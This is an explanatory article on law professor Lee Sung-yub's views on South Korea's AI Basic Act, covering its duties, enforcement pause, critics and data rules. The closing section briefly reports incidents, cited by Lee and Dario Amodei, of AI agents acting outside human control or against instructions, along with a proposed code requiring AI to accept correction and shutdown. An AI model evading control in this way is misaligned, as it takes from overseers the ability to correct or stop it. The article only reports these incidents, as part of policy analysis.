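# Lee Sung-yub on Korea's AI Basic Act and technology regulation

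## Who is Lee Sung-yub, and what does the AI Basic Act require?

Lee Sung-yub (이성엽) is a professor at Korea University's Graduate School of Management of Technology in Seoul. He specialises in technology and data law and comments in the Korean press on how far the state should regulate artificial intelligence. Much of that debate concerns South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. It is a general law on AI that both supports the industry and imposes duties on companies. Some translators call it the AI Framework Act.

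Lee came to the subject through government and private practice. According to a profile published with a June 2024 interview in Asia Economy, a Seoul business daily, he has a law degree from Korea University and a doctorate in law from Seoul National University. He also studied at Seoul National University's Graduate School of Public Administration and the University of Minnesota Law School. The profile dates his passing of the state's administrative examination, a route into the civil service, to 1992, but *The Korean Data Law and Policy Association to Hold the 1st Regular Academic Conference*, a May 2020 report by Choi, gives the year as 1991. He then worked at the Ministry of Information and Communication and at the law firm Kim & Chang, and has taught at Korea University since 2017.

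He was also the founding president of the Korea Data Law and Policy Association, an academic society established on 15 January 2020 that studies the use and protection of data. By June 2020 it had about 100 active members from law, economics, management, media studies and engineering, according to Kim's *Seongyeop Lee, President of the Korea Data Law Policy Association*. Lee was still president at the time of the June 2024 interview. His name also appears in English as Lee Seong-yeop, Lee Seong-yeob and Lee Sung-yeop, and the 2024 interview uses two of these spellings.

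### How the Act came about

The first AI bill reached the National Assembly in July 2020, according to *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), the statement that the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) issued on the Act's passage. The text that passed, after more than four years of argument, merges 19 bills from the Assembly's 22nd term. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, attributes five of them to the ruling party, 12 to the opposition and two to members of both sides jointly.

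The Assembly's science and ICT committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, and the judiciary committee approved it on 17 December. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Kyoungjin Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the parties agreed on the bill during the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law and impeachment. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, allowing a year to prepare.

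Most of the Act is about promoting industry. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles, including three that the Assembly added later. Chapter III, the longest, covers research support, training data, start-ups, skilled workers, data centres and industrial clusters. Only six articles, 31 to 36, place duties on companies. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, 2026) reports that lawmakers say 80 to 90 percent of the Act promotes industry. The article count roughly supports this, but it is a poor measure of how much work the six articles can create for companies.

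### Who has duties, and for which systems

The duties fall on two kinds of "AI business operators". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide to the Act, describes AI developers as those who develop and provide AI, and AI-using businesses as those who offer products or services built with AI that someone else developed. Individuals and public bodies can be either. The Act also applies to systems abroad that affect users or markets in Korea, as the law firm Cooley notes, with an exception for national security.

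Using AI does not by itself make a company an AI business. According to the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱) in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), a shop that connects an outside language model to its customer-service chatbot is an AI-using business, but a firm does not become one just because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

What an AI business must do depends mainly on the type of system. The heaviest set of duties attaches to high-impact AI, and the definition has two parts, both of which a system must meet. It must have the potential to affect human life, safety or fundamental rights significantly, and it must operate in a listed field. The translation of the Act by CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives these fields:

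- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices, including digital ones
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operations of transport vehicles, facilities and systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on eligibility
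- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add fields by decree. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean Act does not ban any type of AI outright.

Under Article 33, AI businesses must check for themselves whether a product is high-impact AI before offering it, and they may ask MSIT for formal confirmation if they are unsure. The draft enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details, gave the ministry 30 days to answer, according to Asia Economy's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. Seungmin Helen Lee writes that under an earlier version of the draft, the ministry was to consider how widely the system is used, how severe and frequent the risks to basic rights are, and the application's particular features. She considers the definition still unclear, which is understandable because much depends on what counts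 as "significant", even though the list of fields is fairly concrete.

A business that offers high-impact AI must, under Article 34:

- draw up and run a risk-management plan
- be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data
- have a plan for protecting users
- put people in charge of overseeing the system
- keep documents that show it has done all this

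The draft decree added a duty to publish the main measures, with an exception for trade secrets. Under Article 35, the business only has to "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on basic rights beforehand. It has a commercial incentive to do so, since public bodies must give priority to products that have gone through such an assessment.

Article 31 sets notice and labelling requirements for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, sound, images or video. Users must be told in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and generative AI output must carry a label. Realistic synthetic sound, images and video need a clearer notice, although artistic works may be labelled in a way that does not spoil the work. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a logo or on-screen message can be enough inside a chatbot or game, but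 content that users can download or share needs clearer marking. Lee Kwang-wook mentions exceptions for cases where the use of AI is already obvious and for purely internal use.

A third set of duties, in Article 32, applies to very large models, those trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A model must also meet other criteria, which according to the International Trade Administration include using state-of-the-art technology and having a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for managing them, and send MSIT the results.

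Finally, Article 36 requires foreign companies without an office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if they meet any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

### What happens when a company breaks the rules

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars. Seungmin Helen Lee compares this with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros and doubts that it would mean much to a medium-sized or large company. For most of the duties, MSIT must first open a fact-finding investigation and then order the company to stop or correct the violation. It can impose a fine only if the company ignores the order. The following breakdown is based on the lists of offences given by DLA Piper and Shin & Kim.

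| Duty | Article | Route to a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI | 31(1) | Direct fine |
| Label generative output and deepfakes | 31(2), 31(3) | Investigation, order, then a fine for ignoring the order |
| Manage the risks of very large models and report to MSIT | 32 | Investigation, order, then a fine for ignoring the order |
| Check whether one's own system is high-impact | 33 | None listed |
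| Take safety and reliability measures for high-impact AI | 34(1) | Investigation, order, then a fine for ignoring the order |
| Make efforts to assess effects on basic rights | 35 | None listed |
| Appoint a domestic representative | 36 | Direct fine |

A company that fails to tell users about its AI risks an immediate fine, while one that runs a high-impact system without human oversight is first ordered to fix the problem. The order may well harm the company more than a fine would, because it can take a product off the market.

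### An example: a hiring tool built on another firm's model

Suppose a company in Seoul sells employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The tool runs on another firm's language model, which the company pays to use.

The company is an AI-using business because it offers a service built on AI that someone else developed. The model's owner is the AI developer. The status of employers who buy the tool is less clear. Lee Kwang-wook's reasoning suggests that they are not AI businesses if they use it only for their own recruitment, but his example was staff summarising documents, whereas ranking applicants affects people outside the firm.

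Before launch, the company has to decide whether the tool is high-impact AI. It very probably is, because hiring is a listed field and a ranking that determines who gets an interview affects people's opportunities. A tool that only found free slots for interviews would probably not qualify. If the company is in doubt, it can ask MSIT.

Assuming the tool is high-impact, the company must tell its users in advance that the product runs on AI. If the tool also writes a short assessment of each candidate, that text is generative output and needs a label. The company must also set up the Article 34 measures: a risk plan, human supervision of the rankings, protection for users, records, and an explanation of how the tool arrives at its results. The explanation is likely to be the hardest part, since it includes an outline of the training data, and the model's owner holds most of that information.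 A sensible company would use its supply contract to require the owner to provide it. Article 3 also gives people affected by an AI system, including rejected candidates, the right to ask for a clear explanation of the result, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible.

The company should also try to assess the tool's effect on basic rights, particularly if it hopes to sell to public bodies. The duties for very large models would normally fall on the model's owner, and only if the model meets the criteria.

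The Act names hiring but not managing staff, so the same software could lose the high-impact label once a candidate has the job, or at least its status would be less clear. One of nine amendment bills that members introduced between late June and early August 2026 would close that gap by adding AI that significantly influences job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management, according to An Se-jun (안세준) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026).

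### The decree, the grace period and the 2026 amendments

The Act left so much to the enforcement decree that companies could not prepare properly without it, and the decree was late. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) had planned to release a draft by the end of June 2025. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that MSIT presented one to the presidential committee on AI strategy on 8 September, describing its approach as "minimum necessary regulation". Formal public notice was due in October, but the English version of the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* gives the notice period as 12 November to 22 December 2025. The government promulgated the final decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect.

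MSIT responded to the short notice with a grace period, which it later widened. In its November release, the ministry promised at least a year without administrative fines. By 22 January 2026 its statement, carried by MLex, also covered fact-finding investigations, and Shin & Kim read this as including corrective orders. According to the International Trade Administration, MSIT now generally defers both investigations and fines for at least one year, but can still act in exceptional cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or violations of human rights. The duties have applied since January 2026, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law, but in ordinary cases investigations will start in late January 2027 at the earliest. MSIT also runs a help desk that advises companies on their obligations. Lee Sung-yub has taken a public position on whether a pause of this kind is wise.

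The Assembly had meanwhile amended the Act before it was even in force. It passed the changes at the end of December 2025, and some of them, such as a reorganisation of the presidential committee, applied from the start. The rest took effect on 21 July 2026 together with a revised decree. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), which describes the draft of that decree, they do the following:

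- Public bodies must give priority to AI products and services when they buy, and an industry association confirms which products qualify. This is separate from MSIT's confirmation of high-impact AI.
- The state can pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them. The draft's list includes disabled people, those aged 65 or over, jobseekers, women returning after a career break and employees of small firms outside the capital region.
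- Ministries can ask for investment in AI start-ups through the government's venture-capital fund.
- Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with MSIT's permission and receive state support for them.

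## What kind of AI law does Lee want, and when should it be enforced?

Lee described the AI law he wanted in a June 2024 interview with Asia Economy, *30% of the 16 Trillion KRW Global LegalTech Market to Receive Investment*, six months before the National Assembly passed the Act. The interview was mostly about software for lawyers, and his answer on AI law was only a few sentences long. He said Korea had concentrated on promoting the industry and had considered "soft norms such as ethics and guidelines" enough for regulation. He wanted the law to support the domestic industry promptly because its competitiveness was weak. He also wanted some binding rules as "minimum regulation", namely measures to make high-risk AI safe and reliable, and duties of notice and disclosure for generative AI.

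### How the Act compares with his 2024 proposal

The Act follows this outline closely. Its longest chapter covers support for the industry, Article 34 requires safety and reliability measures for high-impact AI, and Article 31 requires notices and labels for generative AI. The Act differs most from the outline on speed. The support provisions took effect in January 2026, 19 months after the interview and on the same day as those duties. Some support, such as priority in public purchasing, came only with the July 2026 amendments.

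The Act also has duties that Lee did not mention, including risk management for very large models (Article 32) and domestic representatives for foreign companies (Article 36). It is unclear whether he counts these as minimum regulation. The phrase can mean different things. MSIT uses much the same one for its own approach, and critics of the Act disagree about whether the result is minimal. In his answer, Lee also did not say who should decide whether a system is high-risk or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Much of the later argument has been about those two points.

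Lee's position was moderate at the time. While the bills were before the Assembly, Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, told a public hearing that AI innovation needed special exceptions to existing rules, according to Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*. Lee did not ask for such exceptions in his answer. He accepted that guidelines were no longer enough, which is a step towards regulation as well as support.

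Some evidence supports his premise that Korea was behind. In February 2025, MSIT cited a March 2024 survey that put Korean AI technology 1.3 years behind that of the United States, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. China trailed the United States by 0.9 years, Europe by 1.0 and Japan by 1.5. But the survey predates both the Korean Act and the EU's, so it cannot show that either law slowed anyone. A technology gap is a better reason to spend on data centres and researchers than to impose only light duties on a hospital's diagnostic software.

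In the same interview, Lee compared Korea with the United States on legal technology, not AI law. He noted that six of the world's nine legal-tech companies valued at over a billion dollars were American, called Korea's industry a beginner, and said that the United States, Germany and Japan had given theirs institutional support. This fits his general preference for the state to help young industries.

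### Postponing investigations as well as fines

By late December 2025, a month before the Act took effect, the debate had shifted from what the law should contain to when the state should enforce it. *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (Eo, 2025), an article in the Korea JoongAng Daily, quotes Lee calling for broader restraint. He said regulators should consider "postponing everything from [fact] finding to enforcement" if no serious AI risk arises from intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

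The government had by then promised to suspend fines for at least a year. Companies told Eo that this did not help much, because a fact-finding investigation could damage trust in a brand even if no fine followed. The complaint makes sense because investigations and corrective orders come before most fines, so a pause on fines alone would have left MSIT free to inspect a company's documents and order it to stop offering a product. Article 40 also lets officials visit a company's premises on the basis of a complaint or report alone. Asia Economy reported in February 2025 that this had raised fears that competitors would file false ones. At an Assembly hearing that month, Park Seong-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked for care to ensure that investigations did not infringe companies' rights.

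Lee's proposal would have stopped the process at its first step. By the time the Act took effect, MSIT had extended its own pause to investigations. There is no evidence that Lee influenced this decision, and the industry had been raising the problem for most of a year.

MSIT's pause makes an exception for serious social harm, such as a death or a human-rights violation, regardless of who is to blame. Lee's makes an exception only for serious risks that result from intent or gross negligence.

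Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. An engineer makes an ordinary mistake in an update, the usual tests miss it, and a patient the tool ranked too low dies. MSIT can investigate at once because someone has died. Under Lee's proposal, it would wait because the mistake was neither deliberate nor grossly negligent.

Now suppose that the same company knowingly removes the function that lets nurses override the ranking, because it slows the product down. Staff notice within an hour and nobody is hurt. Lee's exception would allow enforcement here, as the company created a serious risk on purpose. MSIT's probably would not, unless officials treated the exposure of patients to the danger as a violation of their rights. (A deliberate breach with trivial stakes, such as leaving the AI label off a picture of a sofa, would fall within both pauses, because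 Lee's condition requires a serious risk as well as fault.)

Lee's version works better in the second case because it lets the state step in before anyone is hurt. Its rationale is also sensible, since a company that makes an honest mistake about unclear rules does not deserve punishment. In the first case, though, officials can see that a patient has died, but they usually need to investigate to learn whether the engineer was careless or reckless. If they must establish gross negligence before they investigate, they will seldom be able to start. The rationale is also a much better reason to limit fines than to limit investigations, because finding out why a patient died does not punish anyone. Allowing a preliminary inquiry wherever there are signs of gross negligence would solve most of this, but Lee's brief remark does not discuss it.

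The remark also doesn't include an end date. His reasoning suggests that the pause should last until guidelines and institutions are ready, an idea he took from Europe.

### The comparison with Europe

Lee told Eo that the EU's AI Act also requires conformity assessments, which check that high-risk AI systems meet the legal requirements. He said the European Commission had delayed them after finding that guidelines and institutions were not ready. He added that there was "broad agreement" that it was unrealistic to regulate before the foundations were in place.

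At that point the delay was only a proposal, although Lee Sung-yub described it as a decision. The Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to change the date an EU law applies. They agreed, and the Digital Omnibus, the amendment containing the delay, became law in July 2026. According to Lee Kwang-wook, it moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027.

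Lee's account of why the EU delayed was less complete. Unreadiness was one reason, but not the only one. An editorial in the Financial News, a Korean business daily, also urged Korea to learn from the delay, but conceded that the EU had acted partly in response to persistent demands from American technology companies.

The EU delayed the start of its high-risk duties, whereas Korea's MSIT has paused only enforcement. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo (이근우) stresses this distinction in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). A firm that sells a hiring tool in both markets must have its Korean safety measures in place now and its European ones by December 2027. In this respect, Lee Sung-yub asked for less than the EU granted, since he spoke of postponing investigations and enforcement, not the duties themselves.

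The EU kept its transparency duties on schedule. Since 2 August 2026, companies there have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to identify AI-generated content. Article 31 sets out the corresponding duties in Korea, but MSIT's pause generally applies to them. If Korea had followed the European timetable, it would have postponed the duties for high-impact AI and enforced the notices and labels. The European example therefore supports only part of Lee's proposal to postpone "everything".

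Companies also face much smaller fines in Korea than in the EU. According to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026), maximum EU fines range from 1 to 7 percent of global turnover, depending on the violation. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, even 1 percent is 10 billion won, over 300 times the Korean maximum of 30 million won. The high-risk regime that the EU postponed is also more demanding, because in Korea a company classifies its own system and can choose whether to ask MSIT for confirmation. Mistakes made in the first year would cost a company much less in Korea, so the case for a delay is weaker there.

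Events in 2026 give Lee's underlying point some support. Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still confused about labels and about what counts as high-impact AI, despite detailed guidelines, according to Cho Byeo-ri (조벼리) in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, of which 212 (46 percent) concerned transparency. Enquiries are also a sign that companies are trying to comply, so these figures do not prove that the rules are unworkable. They do suggest that the labelling rules, which the EU decided not to postpone, are not easy to comply with.

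Guidelines have not fully settled what counts as high-impact AI. To decide whether a system's effect is significant, MSIT's guidance also considers how far a person really intervenes. Some cases are clear, such as Lee Keun-woo's contrast between an AI that corrects spelling in job applications and one that scores and ranks the applicants. But he also thinks that staff appraisals and promotions could qualify, because the Act mentions hiring and loan assessments only as examples of judgments that affect people's rights. The pending bill to add personnel management to the definition suggests that not everyone shares his reading.

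### Critics who think the Act demands too much

Industry wanted a longer delay than it got. At the February 2025 hearing, Park Seong-ho asked the Assembly to bring in the promotion provisions first and phase in the regulatory ones after a grace period of two to three years. He argued that Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, so its companies would bear the burden of finding out what worked. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the Startup Alliance, which represents Korean start-ups, made a similar complaint when the Act took effect. He said founders resented having to go first, according to Ynetnews.

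Park's request goes further than Lee's in one way, because Park wanted to postpone the regulatory provisions themselves for years. Lee named no period and kept an exception for serious misconduct. Both agree that the state should not enforce rules that companies cannot yet interpret. MSIT had conceded that the law was unfinished. In March 2025 a senior official told the press that the ministry had decided to enact it first and supplement it later, according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. By then the Korean Artificial Intelligence Law Society had set up a committee of 65 experts to study amendments, including clearer definitions and changes to the rules on investigations and sanctions.

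Start-ups have the most specific complaints. One founder told Eo that AI services change constantly, so asking the government to confirm a product's status after every update would be unbearable. Jung Ju-yeon, a policy analyst at the Startup Alliance, expected young companies to avoid health care and education because products in those fields could easily count as high-impact. The Alliance surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect and found that only 2 percent were preparing concrete plans to comply. The other 98 percent includes both firms that did not know the details of the law and firms that knew them but had no specific plan yet, so the figure is less striking than it looks. The Alliance also has an interest in showing that start-ups are struggling. Even so, the survey shows a poor result for a government that had had a year to explain the law.

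The labelling rules have also drawn objections. A source in the media industry told Eo that platforms could prevent misuse by technical means without visible labels, and the Financial News objected that creators who had worked through the night would see their work marked as "AI-generated" because they had used an AI tool at some stage. Some lawmakers have responded with bills. One, from July 2026, would exempt AI used for simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours, and another would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service providers to add visible labels, according to An. Both bills would keep labelling, so they are compatible with the notice duties that Lee supported in 2024.

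The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects to the duties themselves. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) praises the Act for combining strategy, promotion and regulation, but argues that its blunt mandates could undermine the rest. The Korean edition, by Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar, describes the promotion provisions as a possible model for other countries but argues that the regulatory part misdiagnoses the risks of AI. Kim and Omaar think the threshold for very large models, the labelling rules and the high-impact category mostly create paperwork and do little to make companies answerable for harm. They also criticise the Act's broad definition of AI, its rigid obligations on research and development, and its rules that favour small firms.

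Lee and ITIF both want strong support for industry and few burdens, but they disagree more than this suggests. In 2024 Lee asked for two things, safety duties for high-risk AI and disclosure for generative AI, and ITIF thinks the Act's versions of both are largely wasted effort. Its criticism is fair where a duty consists of keeping documents that nobody reads, but less convincing for human oversight. A nurse who can override a faulty ranking protects the patient directly, and the documents help show afterwards whether the company had provided for such overrides.

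### Critics who think it does too little

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, reached the opposite conclusion from industry. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, he called the framework "largely an empty shell". He was writing about the draft decree of September 2025, before MSIT had fixed the length of the grace period. He cited the ministry's plan to suspend fines, its decision not to add any fields to the high-impact list, and its threshold for very large models, which was ten times higher than Europe's. The draft also excused companies that use someone else's AI from taking separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations. Min expected real oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which an experienced agency already enforces.

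Min's argument is strongest on fines. Thirty million won will not deter a large company, and he was right that MSIT wanted to avoid imposing even that. He gives less weight to corrective orders and to the publicity of an investigation, though companies' complaints suggest that they fear these more than the fines. If investigations are what they fear most, the wider pause that Lee proposed, and that MSIT adopted in its own form, removes most of the pressure to comply while it lasts, because it suspends investigations too. Data protection law fills only part of the gap, because an AI system can injure someone without misusing personal data.

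Civil-society groups also object that the Act offers limited protection to people harmed by AI systems, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*. In the same article, the lawyer Junho Lee says the most confusing point is the Act's scope, which covers AI businesses but not those who merely use their products. A patient deals most closely with a hospital, and a job applicant with an employer, but the hospital or employer may count as a user with no duties under the Act. In his 2024 and 2025 statements, Lee Sung-yub discusses the duties of companies and the conduct of regulators, but not remedies for people harmed by AI.

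The most recent criticism came from Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a Korean non-profit organisation for AI ethics. Park Sang-hyuk (박상혁) interviewed him on 1 December 2026 for *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해*, after students had used AI to cheat in connection with the national university entrance exam. Jeon said that the authorities had announced measures only a week before the exam, despite several warnings, including about smart glasses. He called the Act's penalties a slap on the wrist and said that Korea regulated AI less than the United States or China did. He wants a National AI Ethics Committee under the prime minister's office to take overall charge of the subject.

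Jeon would begin with voluntary guidelines and keep legal penalties for serious wrongs such as deepfake sex crimes, which is fairly close to minimum regulation. He differs from Lee on timing because he thinks the state should act before the damage occurs. A pause that ends only when someone has died, or that requires proof of gross negligence, is hard to reconcile with that view. His proposed committee would also address the tension between MSIT's current roles of promoting the AI industry and policing it.

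His comparison with other countries is less persuasive. The American rules he cites are mostly state measures on particular problems, such as chatbots that give children sexual material or information about self-harm. His Chinese example is compulsory labelling of deepfakes, which the Korean Act also requires. Korea has a general law with weak sanctions, so whether it regulates "less" depends on how one measures regulation. The exam scandal is also an awkward example to use against the Act, because the Act's duties fall on AI businesses, not on students who cheat. Jeon suggests a ten-year exam ban for cheats and a light or sound that shows when smart glasses are on. Enforcing the Act earlier would not have provided these remedies, because the first needs exam rules and the second needs product rules.

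## What does Lee say about training data and about slowing frontier AI?

The AI Basic Act has few rules about the data that companies may use to train a model. It also gives the state no specific power to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lee wrote about slowing frontier AI in September 2026. His closest known statement on training data comes from a 2020 interview about changes to Korean privacy law.

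### How Korean law treats personal data in training

The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) governs personal data, and the Personal Information Protection Commission enforces it. Even if a company collected data lawfully, with people's consent or under a contract, it may not be free to train a model on it. Using the data for a new purpose generally requires separate consent or another legal basis, as Bang Eun-ju (방은주) explains in *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"* (2026). The company can instead anonymise or pseudonymise the data. Pseudonymising means removing or replacing details so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. Since 2020, companies have been able to use pseudonymised data without consent for purposes such as statistics and scientific research.

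PIPA also lets a company reuse data in its original form without new consent if the new purpose is reasonably related to the old one. Seungwoo Son, a professor at Chung-Ang University, writes in Asia Economy's *Easing Requirements for 'Additional Use and Provision of Personal Information' Is Key* that a firm may, for example, use its customer records to market its own new product, but may not pass them to another firm for that firm's marketing. A company can also rely on legitimate interest if its interest clearly outweighs the person's rights and the processing stays within a reasonable scope. The company has to make that judgment itself, and the regulator may later disagree.

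In one such disagreement, the government fined the maker of a chatbot called Lee-Luda for violating PIPA. According to Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022), the company built and ran the chatbot with data from 10 billion sentences that it had originally collected for a dating counselling service. This was the first Korean case on whether training an AI falls outside the purpose for which a company collected the data.

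Pseudonymised data is not good enough for every model. The software of a self-driving car has to learn from people's posture and small movements, and blurring the footage can remove what it needs. Until now, companies with this problem have had to apply for a regulatory sandbox, an exemption that normally lasts two years and at most four. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment to PIPA that creates a permanent route, which opens on 9 March 2027. It will let companies train AI on original personal data without consent if the commission approves. Min (2026), in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, lists four conditions in the bill as it stood before the final vote:

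- anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough
- the company has safeguards in place
- the purpose includes a public interest, a social benefit or the protection of people
- the risk of unfair harm to people's interests is markedly low

The commission has 30 days to decide on a new kind of request and 15 days if it has already ruled on a similar one. It published a draft decree on 23 November. According to Park Jin-young (박진영) in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026), companies would have to put someone in charge of the data and delete it once they no longer need it.

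Min objects that the amendment relies on the regulator's judgment where the law should set enforceable limits for companies, and asks who will supervise the regulator. The commission will have to publish information on how it runs the scheme, which partly answers this, because outsiders can then look for a pattern in its decisions. The patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu (권은구) raises a different problem in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026). One sandbox project records unconscious patients in a trauma unit and asks for their consent afterwards, and another trains delivery robots on original street footage. Kwon accepts that both serve the public, but points out that the patients and pedestrians never applied to take part. The permanent route has the same problem.

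### Lee's 2020 interview on data law

Lee has made no known public statement on this amendment or on training generative AI with personal data. In a June 2020 interview with Kim in *The First Step from IT Powerhouse to AI Powerhouse*, Lee, then president of the data law association, called the changes that introduced pseudonymised data a significant advance. He argued that the law should aim to make the use of data safe rather than prevent it, just as the risk of accidents is no reason to stop people driving. His examples of such use were exercise programmes for customers based on data from wearable devices, and warnings of disease based on check-up records and genetic information.

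Lee blamed privacy rules for Korea's slow start in big-data analysis and AI, which he said had made no progress. Japan, he said, had loosened its regulations and overtaken Korea in using data. This explanation now looks too simple. In the March 2024 survey that MSIT later cited, Japan was slightly further behind the United States in AI than Korea was. Korea had loosened its own rules by then, so the survey doesn't refute Lee, but Japan's head start on data did not give it a lasting lead in AI.

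He expected penalties to deal with the risk to privacy. Under the 2020 changes, a company that processes pseudonymised data to identify someone can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its total sales, and poor security can lead to criminal charges. These penalties are serious deterrents, far heavier than any in the AI Basic Act, but they work less well for training because a fine does not remove a person's records from a finished model. The comparison with driving is also weak, because Kwon's trauma patients, unlike drivers, did not choose to take the risk.

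Much of the interview was about uncertainty. Lee complained that the government's detailed rules had shifted the emphasis back to protection in response to civic groups, undermining a law meant to promote the use of data. Son similarly complained that a draft decree required companies to meet four conditions at once before using data for a new purpose, while EU law required only that the new purpose not be incompatible with the original one.

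Lee also said civic groups had sued some companies that followed official guidelines. He wanted clear guidelines that would remove the legal risk for anyone who complied, and suggested an official body to interpret ambiguous cases. In 2020 he also hoped for a grace period of six months to a year before the state enforced the new law. In December 2025 he again asked for a pause in enforcement, this time of the AI Basic Act and without an end date.

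The new PIPA route offers some of this certainty, because a company gets an official answer before it trains the model. But Lee asked for guidelines that any company could follow without applying, and his remarks were mainly about pseudonymised data. They do not show whether he would support training on original records.

### The June 2026 bill on non-personal training data

On 26 June 2026 Lee Hoon-gi (이훈기) of the Democratic Party and nine other members introduced a bill that would amend the AI Basic Act to state that developers may use training data that is not personal information. According to An, the sponsors want to fill a gap in the law, since PIPA does not directly govern such data. As of 7 August, all nine amendment bills introduced that summer were still at the committee or public-notice stage.

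The bill may change less than it seems to, because PIPA does not stop anyone from using non-personal data. The remaining obstacles are mainly copyright, contracts and trade secrets. For example, the bill would confirm that a company may train a model on vibration readings from factory machines, since they identify nobody, but the company would still need the factory owner to hand them over. If the company wants to train on news articles, the publisher's copyright matters more than privacy, and it is unclear whether a general principle in the AI Basic Act would affect that copyright. The articles also name people. Large collections of text nearly always mix personal and non-personal data, and a developer would have to separate the two before relying on the new rule.

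The government has concentrated on the supply of data. Kim Mi-jung (김미정) reported in *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026) that the Cabinet approved a different amendment to the Act on 13 October. Training data created in government projects must go to AI Hub, a public platform, and developers will be able to use a single service to find where public and private data is held, according to Lee Kyung-tae (이경태) in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026). This will probably help a small company more than a statement of principle would, because a right to use data is of little use if the company cannot find any.

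### The September 2026 column on slowing AI

Lee's column *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* ("The need for and feasibility of pacing AI") appeared in the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper, on 27 September 2026. It begins with "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. As Lee summarises it, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was entering a stage of recursive self-improvement, in which it speeds up the research that produces better AI, and because AI agents had acted in ways nobody had instructed.

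On the same day, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed sympathy with the essay's aims. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown or doubted it was a good idea. Lee adds that Microsoft stressed human control, whether or not development slows, and proposed a code of conduct requiring AI to obey human commands to correct it or shut it down.

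Lee then gives his own explanation of why alarm had grown. He cites cases from 2025 and 2026, some of them in a controlled simulation, in which AI agents acted outside human control. He also points to the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month. It scored 99.9 percent under the most favourable conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, and was well ahead of earlier models in difficult mathematics, software development, scientific research and cybersecurity. Lee emphasises that the model can use the web and other software directly, and can plan and pursue a complicated goal over a long period.

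Lee treats the incidents and the test results as facts. He reports Amodei's claim about recursive self-improvement without saying whether he agrees. He also writes that observers regard Astra as effectively the start of the era of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Korean phrase does not identify these observers or make clear whether Lee is one of them. His account of the alarm does not imply that he wants development to slow down.

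The two causes of alarm also point to different remedies. If the problem is agents escaping control, the natural response is to restrict what they can reach and make sure people can stop them, as in Microsoft's code. A company could do that without slowing the training of its next model. Rapid gains in ability are a better argument for slowing down, because regulators and safety researchers need time to understand each model before the next one arrives.

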